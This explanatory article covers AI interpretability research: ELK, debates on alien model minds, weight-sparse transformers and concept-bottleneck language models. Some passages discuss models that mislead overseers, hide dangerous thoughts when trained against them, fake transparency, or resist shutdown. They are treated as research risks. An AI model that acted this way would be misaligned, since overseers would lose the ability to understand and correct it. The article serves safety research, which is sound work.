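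The same penalty could select an honest reporter for a small model and a misleading one for a larger model, with no sign of the change in the training score. This supports the pessimists' case by giving a specific way a method could work now and fail later.

Christiano and colleagues consider several other remedies and find a possible failure for each. In one, people operate the vault themselves, try to fool other people, and then report what really happened. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that draws the best possible conclusions using human concepts. Such a reporter would still miss an attack that exploited a fact about transistors that no person understands.

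Training may discover useful patterns with far fewer resources than anyone would need to explain them, even if AI assistants could help people understand more. For example, building a system that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more resources than building one that predicts its shape. People could also try to adopt a predictor's model of the world directly, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a human concept such as "diamond".

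ARC later offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator outputs "yes" whether the diamond is real or fake. The organisers pointed out that a reporter could earn this reward by randomly varying its answers.

These examples show that failure is possible, but not that it is likely. ARC deliberately studies the worst case and rejects a method as soon as it finds one coherent situation in which the method fails. It does this because a method that works for human-level systems might break down soon afterwards and leave no time to develop another. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy differences that people would not recognise as concepts at all than about the neat mismatch between everyday objects and exotic physics, which they do not expect. But in 2021 they thought it possible that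 language models mostly used human concepts that researchers had yet to find.

The report also gives a reason for hope, since recognising a correct translation may be much easier than inventing the underlying theory. If aliens handed over the program that runs our universe, people might be able to match its parts to everyday objects within a few years, even if discovering its rules for themselves would have taken tens of thousands. A full translation may not be necessary either. ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposes flagging predictions that arise in an unusual way inside the model, which could expose a faked diamond without explaining everything the model represents.

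### Yudkowsky and Soares on alien minds

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI systems built with current methods to have inhuman minds and goals, and they conclude that humanity should stop trying to build superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how little anyone now understands about what happens inside AI models. In an online supplement to the book, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they compare modern models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could explain exactly what every number in it meant. Developers "grow" modern models instead, and cannot explain their numbers this way. Pachocki also writes that AI is "grown, more than designed", in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares guess, without offering a calculation, that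 interpretability is between one fiftieth and one five-thousandth as advanced as it needs to be.

One of their own examples only partly supports this case. When researchers at the independent lab Transluce asked a small Llama model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, it chose 9.11. They found strong activity in parts of the model associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the activity linked to dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. The mistake was strange, but it came from familiar concepts applied in the wrong place, and people could understand it once they had found those concepts.

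Yudkowsky and Soares expect such successes to become rarer. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, they argue that current models probably have fairly simple thoughts compared with a superintelligence, and that the thoughts of smarter systems will be harder to understand. They add that reading a dangerous thought would not show developers how to remove its cause. If developers trained a model until they no longer detected the thought, they might only have taught it to hide the thought. Models designed to be readable could learn the same thing if developers reward them for looking transparent.

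Language models learn to predict the writing of many different people, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* that this need not make the models resemble any of those people. They compare such a model to an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. She does not become drunk by doing this, and if she did, her predictions would get worse.

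The dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* challenges the actress analogy with the case of modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders used to read a clock. A network that learns to predict the answers may do so by carrying out the arithmetic, so whether predicting something involves doing it depends on the task. The actress stays sober, but she can't predict drunk people well without understanding drunkenness. Her example is a much stronger reason to doubt that models share human feelings and motives than to doubt that they have human concepts.

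Odd behaviour is similarly limited as evidence. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another of the book's supplements, notes that conversations between several language models can turn into very strange gibberish, and that other models admire prose by GPT-5 that Yudkowsky and Soares consider terrible. Both are signs that models differ from people, but they don't establish whether researchers could understand the cause by looking inside the models.

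### Whether alien has to mean unsafe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the book's argument shortly before joining Anthropic and disagreed with it on two points. He first argues that models learn from human text what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" before developers start to shape their behaviour, so those concepts are available to guide what the models do. By contrast, evolution could not make people care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of history nobody had the concept. Carlsmith adds that interpretability researchers often find representations that people recognise, but warns that this evidence is selective, because researchers are more likely to notice and report a feature they can name.

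Training on human text is good evidence that models will have human concepts, but weaker evidence that they will keep using them for problems whose solutions don't appear in any human text.

Carlsmith also argues that a system can be alien and still be safe enough. Image classifiers misread specially altered pictures that would fool no person, which suggests that they do not see as people do, yet they can be reliable enough for practical use, including on unfamiliar images. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems that pursue long-term goals with enormous power, where a small flaw in the goals could be catastrophic. Carlsmith would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. Such a system's idea of resisting shutdown could differ slightly from a person's without causing a disaster, as long as it refused to resist in the situations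 it actually met.

This weakens the argument that alien systems would be catastrophic, but it doesn't show that people will be able to understand them. Carlsmith finds it plausible that models will stay strange or become stranger as they grow more powerful, and concedes that strangeness makes their behaviour in new situations harder to predict. Carlsmith also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to refuse power. When a system's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do, people have a greater need for some other way to understand it.

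### Whether AI overseers could keep up

Hubinger accepts much of Olah's curve but thinks its final fall may only reflect the limits of an unaided person. A person working with AI assistants, whom he calls an "amplified" overseer, might still understand stronger models, so interpretability could level off or even keep rising. Hubinger also points out that methods that work up to human level, or slightly beyond, would still be very useful if AI improved gradually. But AI may not improve gradually. Summarizing Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's internal results lead Pachocki to expect AI systems to be improving themselves within a few years.

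Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a weak AI assistant will not understand a stronger system, and that an assistant clever enough to understand it may be dangerous too.

How serious this problem is depends on why the stronger system is hard to follow. If a solution is merely long, the overseer can be much less capable than the system that found it. A simple program can check each line of a formal proof, and assistants can summarise separate parts for people to compare. Wordless reasoning is harder to oversee, because the assistant first has to extract the steps from the model's internal numbers. If the reasoning uses unfamiliar concepts, the assistant still has to explain them to a person, and ARC's protein example suggests that this could take far more resources than training the original model. Hubinger's reply is therefore most convincing for long solutions and least convincing for unfamiliar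 concepts, which Olah expected to be the first source of difficulty.

### Four questions that evidence can address

The two positions make different predictions about four things that researchers can measure:

1. **What does readable design cost?** Researchers can train a readable model and an ordinary one to the same level of performance and compare the computation each needs. If the gap stays small as models grow, developers have less reason to give up on readable designs. If it keeps widening, such designs will probably remain research tools.
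2. **Can developers keep written reasoning readable?** They can test whether someone who reads a model's reasoning still detects misbehaviour as models improve, and how much the models can do without writing anything down.
3. **Can people learn what a stronger model knows?** In fields where models already outperform experts, researchers can teach experts a model's methods and then test them on new problems without its help. If experts only come to trust the model more, they have not learned what it knows.
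4. **Do models move away from human concepts as they improve?** Researchers can compare the representations of weaker and stronger models with the way people sort the same cases. Olah's curve predicts that the match will improve until about human level and then decline. If the world largely determines which concepts are useful, the match should hold up beyond that point, at least for familiar things.

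## What readable circuits cost: transformers trained with mostly zero weights

In November 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of ordinary language models with readable ones, which are transformers trained so that nearly all their weights are zero. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly one part of a network affects another. Each neuron in these "weight-sparse" models has only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary "dense" model, according to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

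Some of the resulting circuits (small sets of parts and connections that each carry out one behaviour) are small enough to draw on a whiteboard. But Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2 and learned from Python code that OpenAI had generated with larger models. Training follows the usual procedure, except that after each update the software keeps only the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps every weight at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the software still computes updates for it and keeps the new value if it is large enough.

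Limiting the number of non-zero weights discourages superposition, because spreading a concept across many units uses more of them. Suppose the outputs of ten neurons depend on whether the current token is inside a string. If the model stores that fact in one channel of the residual stream, it needs one weight to write the fact and ten to read it. If it spreads the fact over 50 channels, it needs 50 weights to write it and 500 to read it. A dense model has those weights anyway, but a sparse model would have to take the extra 539 from other tasks. Designers can also widen a sparse model without adding non-zero weights, which gives more concepts a channel of their own.

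Dense models also contain "interference weights", connections that exist only because unrelated concepts share units. In a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that forcing weights to zero is a simple way to be sure no interference weights remain, but comes at "a terrible cost".

### Cutting a model down to one circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to test whether the sparse models were easier to understand. In each task, the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between `.add` and `+=`.

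For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it. Pruning removes nodes, which are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. The researchers "ablated" each removed node by freezing it at its average value over the training text, so that it carried no information about the current input. An optimiser learned which nodes to keep, with a penalty for wrong answers and another for every node it kept, until the circuit just met a target loss of 0.15. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so this target corresponds to

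$$p = e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$$

A circuit that met the target therefore typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The researchers measured interpretability by counting the edges left in the circuit, which are the non-zero weights that connect its nodes, and averaging the count over the 20 tasks.

### Closing a string

A Python string that opens with a single quote must close with a single quote, and likewise for double quotes. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it relies on one attention head. The head scores each earlier position by multiplying a "query" from the current position by that position's "key", then averages the positions' "values", weighted by those scores. The circuit works like this:

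1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quote of either kind. This is the quote detector.
2. Another neuron in that layer is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote. This is the quote-type classifier.
3. In layer 10, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key. The query is a positive constant, so the head puts most of its weight on the opening quote and little on the text in between.
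4. The same head uses the quote-type classifier as its value, which copies the type of quote to the final position. A positive result favours a closing double quote and a negative one a closing single quote.

In an invented example, the query times the key is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens. The opening quote then gets $e^8/(e^8+20)$, or about 99%, of the attention. If its value is −1, which marks a single quote, the head outputs about −0.99.

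The quote-type classifier uses one number for two features, as in the earlier example of French and dogs. Sparse training doesn't prevent this kind of sharing, which needs no extra weights. The sharing is harmless here because a string never opens with both kinds of quote.

The two neurons and the attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that a person could find the circuit by following its connections, without knowing the task in advance. They also checked one of the circuit's nodes across the whole training text and found that its activation was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though they chose this node because it was unusually clean.

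### Counting brackets

Another task asks whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it sits inside another list. The circuit starts with a detector for opening brackets. An attention head gives every token about the same weight, so it computes the detector's average over the text so far:

$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{\text{opening brackets}}{\text{tokens}}$$

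A later head checks whether this signal is above a threshold and, if so, produces two closing brackets. Dividing by the number of tokens makes the circuit unreliable, as this example with an invented threshold of 0.15 shows:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Closing brackets predicted | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | Yes |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Yes |
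| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | No |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | No |

Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of input that the circuit should get wrong, and the model failed on both. The full model failed on the long lists, as did the pruned one, and the full model's errors correlated with the strength of the depth signal. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

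This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs they had not used to find it. The dense models' failure suggests they may count brackets similarly, but two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

The bracket circuit was also much harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the simplified account leaves out 59 other attention channels and neurons, which have 1,217 more connections. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task. They spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits that they picked because they looked simple. The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, and they describe the model's computation there as only partly interpretable.

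When Gao posted the work on the Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would extend to things like the goals a model uses to make important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to interpret a whole model of about GPT-3's ability. That would test whether the work extends to such goals more directly than explaining how a model closes quotation marks.

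### Smaller circuits at the same loss

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Gao and colleagues found that a circuit could still do its task when they froze everything outside it, so the circuit was sufficient. When they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed, so it was also necessary.

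Making a model of fixed size sparser simplified its circuits but worsened its predictions. Making it wider with the same number of non-zero weights improved both, because each of those weights could go in more places. This is the most hopeful result for people who want to design readable models, since it means capability and interpretability can improve together.

Training for longer improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. The researchers also could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge.

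### Why zeros are expensive

Today's chips run a model that is 99.9% zeros inefficiently because they are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the units designed for such multiplication, and about 60 trillion in all its other units. When the non-zero weights are scattered irregularly, the fast units spend most of their time multiplying by zero. Training requires additional computation because the software must also compute updates for the zeroed weights to decide which ones to bring back.

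Better software could narrow the gap, and Gao and colleagues list several improvements they have not made. But they argue that even on a chip designed for them, sparse models could not match the efficiency of dense ones, because the chip would need space for wiring that can connect any weight to any unit. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of leading systems. At their estimated ratio, a training run that costs $10 million for a dense model would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion for a sparse one, and each later use of the model would also cost more.

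Their estimate is a range for small models. It doesn't show whether the ratio rises or falls as models grow, which is the question that matters most in the dispute over readable design.

### A small circuit can still be wrong

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for understanding, and that in harder tasks some concepts are still spread across several nodes. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) identifies a more serious problem: pruning can produce a neat circuit that the original model doesn't use.

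Drori trained small two-layer models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks and a weaker advantage on a third. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The circuit for a sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

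Another test asked for the final pronoun in sentences such as "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by picking the opposite of the second person's. The full model still gave the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits only picked the opposite of the second person's gender, and failed almost completely when the genders matched.

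Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising. The two studies also removed nodes differently. OpenAI froze them at their averages, while Drori set them to zero, which gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that OpenAI's method would have given more faithful circuits, but that they would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

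These findings make the sixteenfold difference harder to interpret, because it compares the sizes of pruned circuits. Drori proposes measuring it again with a better pruning method. The findings weaken the bracket result less, because the long lists also caused errors in the unpruned model.

### Bridges to ordinary models

If sparse models cannot compete with dense ones, they might still help explain them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two before every attention and MLP component. Let $h^{\mathrm{d}}$ be the dense model's internal state at one of these points and $h^{\mathrm{s}}$ the sparse model's. Each bridge has an encoder $f$ and a decoder $g$, which learn to make

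$$f(h^{\mathrm{d}}) \approx h^{\mathrm{s}}, \qquad g(h^{\mathrm{s}}) \approx h^{\mathrm{d}}$$

Training also uses hybrids of the two models. A hybrid starts its computation in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other, and the sparse model is trained to make the hybrid's predictions match those of the original dense model.

A researcher can then change a readable part of the sparse model and translate that change into the dense one. In one experiment, the text contained a double-quoted string. The researchers set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote and carried the change across a bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In another, they made the line `return True` look like `while True`, which should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker.

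Both tests are preliminary and used a four-layer dense model. Training a bridged sparse model to cover everything a leading model can do would be far too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on text relevant to a single important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

They also hope that sparse and dense models share common circuit patterns, so that researchers could learn the patterns in small readable models and then look for them in large ones. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows how hard this is to check. Sheng and Fu trained dense and sparse versions of a model with about 416 million weights to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. When they compared the circuits in a dense version and one that was 75% zeros, the two seemed to use many of the same attention heads. But much of that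 overlap came from a fixed rule for choosing among heads with equal scores, and it fell sharply when they broke the ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

### Understanding one weight at a time

A circuit shows what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people can say when a single weight matters across all of a model's data. Their method also avoids the pruning problem, because it removes one weight at a time and leaves the rest of the model intact.

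They set a weight to zero and find the places in the text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then looks at those places and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a guess $f$, they leave the weight out everywhere except where $f$ says it matters, and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

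$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss of the full model, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss when the weight is active only where $f$ applies. If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404, and restoring it in the predicted places brings the loss down to 2.3401, recovery is 75%, which just passes. For a guess to pass, restoring the weight everywhere else must also recover no more than 25% of the increase in loss. The guess may apply to at most half of the text, because otherwise a guess that the weight always matters would pass.

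Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then checked each guess on new text. In the strictest check, they used ten separate samples and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on one new sample | Passes the strictest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
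| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. By the strictest check, the share of weights that could be understood was about six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. About one in eight of the dense model's weights had a plausible explanation that failed when the researchers tested it on new text.

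Some descriptions were more precise than a label for a whole neuron. In OpenAI's model, one neuron seemed to detect numbers. The method described each of its nine non-zero input weights separately, with descriptions such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Still, 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model failed the strictest check. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most of a sparse model's weights are accounted for, but mainly because so many are zero and zero weights need no explanation. Some failures may come from the method, since its short functions look only at nearby tokens and cannot easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Even a successful description specifies when a weight matters but not what it computes.

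### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Later work has cut the cost by making something other than the original weights sparse, or by starting from a finished model.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) train existing models further so that each token attends to far fewer others. They increase the pressure toward sparsity only while the loss stays near a set target. In OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights, 0.44% of the attention links remained active, and the target allowed the loss to rise only from 2.25 to 2.29. Some circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges. The method takes little compute and works on a fairly large model, but it doesn't limit how many concepts a neuron responds to.

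Limiting the number of active neurons addresses that problem. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active at once. An automated judge described each sampled neuron and used the description to predict when that neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense one. That is far less than a hundredfold increase in computation, but a model that writes children's stories is far less capable than a leading system.

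Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, keep the dense model and rewrite its weights. They approximate each weight matrix $W$ as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each unit between $A$ and $B$ then has only a few connections, and researchers can remove a unit to see what it does. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way. The loss was 3.90 at first and fell to 3.44 after some further training. A model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights reached 3.45. The rewriting used 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch, but the smaller figure excludes the text used to train GPT-2 originally.

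If this method worked on a leading model, developers could train the model in the ordinary way and make it readable afterwards, which would weaken the case for redesigning models from the start. Yan and colleagues have tried the method on the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, but they replaced only one of its matrices. The rewritten GPT-2 is also much less sparse than OpenAI's models, with about 68% zeros. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each of its units stands for a single concept.

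## What named concepts cost: language models that predict through labelled ideas

Weight-sparse transformers make connections traceable throughout a network, but they are very inefficient. A more efficient option is to leave most of the network as it is and make only its last step readable, so that the model bases each prediction on ideas that people have named.

The design dates from 2020, when Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays. It first estimated features that a radiologist would recognise, such as bone spurs, and then computed the grade from those estimates alone. If the model wrongly reported a bone spur, a doctor could correct that estimate and get a new grade. Such a model needs training examples labelled with concepts as well as answers. This labelling is manageable for knee X-rays, but a language model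 would need concepts covering everything people write about, and nobody had such a list.

Guide Labs, Adebayo's company, announced *Steerling-8B* (2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters that makes its predictions partly through more than 33,000 named concepts. In the model's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) claim that readable design carries a small, fixed penalty and that models become easier to understand as they grow. Both claims contradict the pessimists.

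### A dictionary of 33,732 concepts

People could not label more than a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs automated the work. An existing language model, Mistral Small, tagged 44 million short passages with about 10 to 15 tags each, such as "video-games" and "streaks" for a passage about Pokémon. This produced about 14 million different tags. Software grouped them by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral Small named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, such as "Fire behavior and resistance". The company added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 relevant to alignment. A smaller model then applied the whole list to about 11 billion passages.

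A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Guide Labs tested the names on people. Nine annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. Annotators then compared names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. Mistral Small's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, and names written by other people scored 3.50.

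The names are therefore reasonable, but the labels on individual passages are less accurate. Mistral Small, again the judge, gave the labels an average score of 2.94 on passages the labelling model had not seen, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present and 2 that the link is tangential. People who rated small samples of earlier labels gave slightly higher scores than Mistral Small did.

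### How the model scores a word

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in blanked-out tokens instead of predicting the next one. Guide Labs chose this design partly because the model is trained with blanks that stand for missing information. Researchers can therefore blank out a word in the prompt and see how the output changes without giving the model an input unlike its training data.

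Just before the final multiplication that scores every possible token, Steerling rewrites the internal state as a sum:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is the activation of labelled concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the direction that represents it. $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the corresponding activation and direction for each of 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model learns during training, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts are active at each position.

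The last step only multiplies this state by a list of numbers $W_y$ for each token $y$, so the token's score $\ell_y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose the model is completing "She put her savings into" and the candidates are "bonds" and "jars". With invented numbers, the score for "bonds" could be:

| Part of the sum | Activation | Match with "bonds" | Contribution |
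|---|---|---|---|
| Investing (labelled) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Risk (labelled) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A concept with no label | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Residual | | | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

If "jars" scores 1.0, the probability of "bonds" is $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{1})$, or about 88%. Setting the investing concept's activation to zero, with everything else unchanged, lowers the score for "bonds" to 1.2. If the concept added nothing to the score for "jars", the probability of "bonds" falls to 55%. "Bonds" is still more likely than "jars", mostly because of a concept that nobody has named.

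Subtracting a concept also raises the score of every word that the concept would have lowered. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Its method therefore lowers the scores of the words that a concept would have raised and leaves the others unchanged.

Training has four goals. The model has to predict text well, and its labelled activations have to match the labels. The unlabelled concepts have to reproduce what the labelled ones leave out, and the two groups should overlap as little as possible. A label applies to a whole passage, so training combines the activations $k_t$ at each token $t$ into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

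$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Two tokens with activations of 0.5 give 0.75, for example, if the rest are at zero.

### The gap in loss

The fairest way to measure how much the concept module raises a model's loss is to train the same model with and without it, using the same amount of computation. Madsen and colleagues did this for small next-token and diffusion models. They conclude that the module raises the loss by a small amount that does not grow with scale.

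They plot the losses in nats but do not give a figure for the gap. A gap of $g$ nats multiplies the typical probability of the right token by $e^{-g}$, so a gap of 0.1 nats would lower a 20% chance to about 18%.

Madsen and colleagues used small models with the concept module to forecast Steerling-8B's loss. They predicted 2.61 nats and measured 2.72, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 6.6% for the right token instead of the forecast 7.4%. That is a good forecast across a 250-fold increase in computation, but the published difference of 0.11 nats doesn't measure how much the concept module worsens prediction, because all the models compared have the module. Guide Labs did not train an otherwise identical opaque model to compare with Steerling-8B.

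The missing number matters because a small gap in loss can take a lot of computation to close. For the ordinary next-token models, loss fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.060, so ten times the computation reduced loss by about 13%. At that rate, a model whose loss was 5% higher (about 0.14 nats at a loss of 2.8) would need more than twice the computation to catch up. That would still be far less than the hundredfold increase in computation for weight-sparse transformers.

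The evidence that the gap stays fixed is encouraging, but the readable and opaque models share training budgets only from about $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ operations, a tenfold range. The "three orders of magnitude" in the technical report depend on Steerling-8B itself. Within the shared range, the fitted curves show the gap shrinking, because loss fell faster in models with the concept module. Madsen and colleagues sensibly do not conclude that readable models will overtake opaque ones, since the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in their smallest model and puts that model at an artificial disadvantage.

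The module's share falls to 4% in Steerling and would fall below 1% in a leading model only if the list of concepts stayed the same length. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each labelled concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers at Steerling's width, so a million concepts would add about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now. Compression could reduce that number, as it already does for the unlabelled concepts.

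### Comparison with other models

Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The first column of scores below comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, and the second leaves out the two mathematics tests.

| Model | Average of seven tests | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
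| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** | **61.8** |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

The company says Steerling comes within about 10% of these models on average. Steerling's average of 51.6 is 6.2 points, or about 11%, below the mean of the six averages, 57.8. It is 23% below the average of the best model, OLMo 2.

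Steerling's lead over the two weakest models comes from school-level mathematics problems, on which it scores 44.4, compared with 13.1 for LLaMA 2 and 17.4 for DeepSeek. It scored 14.0 before a final stage of training with more mathematics. Steerling comes last on the other five tests combined.

The comparison shows that a model with this design can be useful, but not whether named concepts made Steerling worse, because the models differed in other ways too. Steerling was trained with less computation than its rivals, and Guide Labs made mistakes in training that had little to do with concepts. For example, the company blanked out too much of the text late in the main run, and scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by about a quarter from their peak before the final stage restored them.

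### Whether larger models are easier to read

Madsen and colleagues measure interpretability in four ways:

- **Concept loss** is the average penalty for wrong guesses about which labelled concepts a passage contains.
- **Independence loss** is the extent to which the labelled and unlabelled parts of the sum vary together. It is zero if they have no linear relationship.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of a token's score that comes from labelled and unlabelled concepts instead of the residual, ignoring plus and minus signs.
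- **Concept alignment** is a rating from 1 to 5, again by Mistral Small, of how well the words that a concept raises most match the concept's name.

The table shows how the measures changed for diffusion models. The first two columns of values come from the curves that Guide Labs fitted to its small models.

| Measure | Better if | $10^{19}$ operations | $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations | Forecast for Steerling | Measured in Steerling |
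|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 15 | 7 | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Concept alignment | Higher | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four measures improved across the small models, though individual models varied a lot around the curves. Steerling did better than forecast on independence and worse on contribution and alignment.

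Other results from the same company make the trend look weaker. In a trial run, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an alignment of about 3.7 with less than a hundredth of Steerling's computation, so nearly all the improvement came early. Steerling's own alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of its main run and ended at 3.73, and its independence loss rose sharply in the last third. Guide Labs blames its training schedule for the rise, which it partly reversed in the final stage. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier study that used different measures, found that the ability to detect concepts stayed flat as models grew.

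Concept loss is also hard to interpret, because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. If each passage has eight labels, a model that ignored the text and gave all 33,732 concepts the same small probability would already have a loss of about 0.002. A better sign is that, according to Guide Labs, Steerling scores passages containing a concept above passages without it about 96% of the time.

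The concept module keeps working in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and its parts become easier to separate as the models grow. The evidence supports this more modest claim, not the company's. The result is still useful because larger networks have more ways to route information around a constraint.

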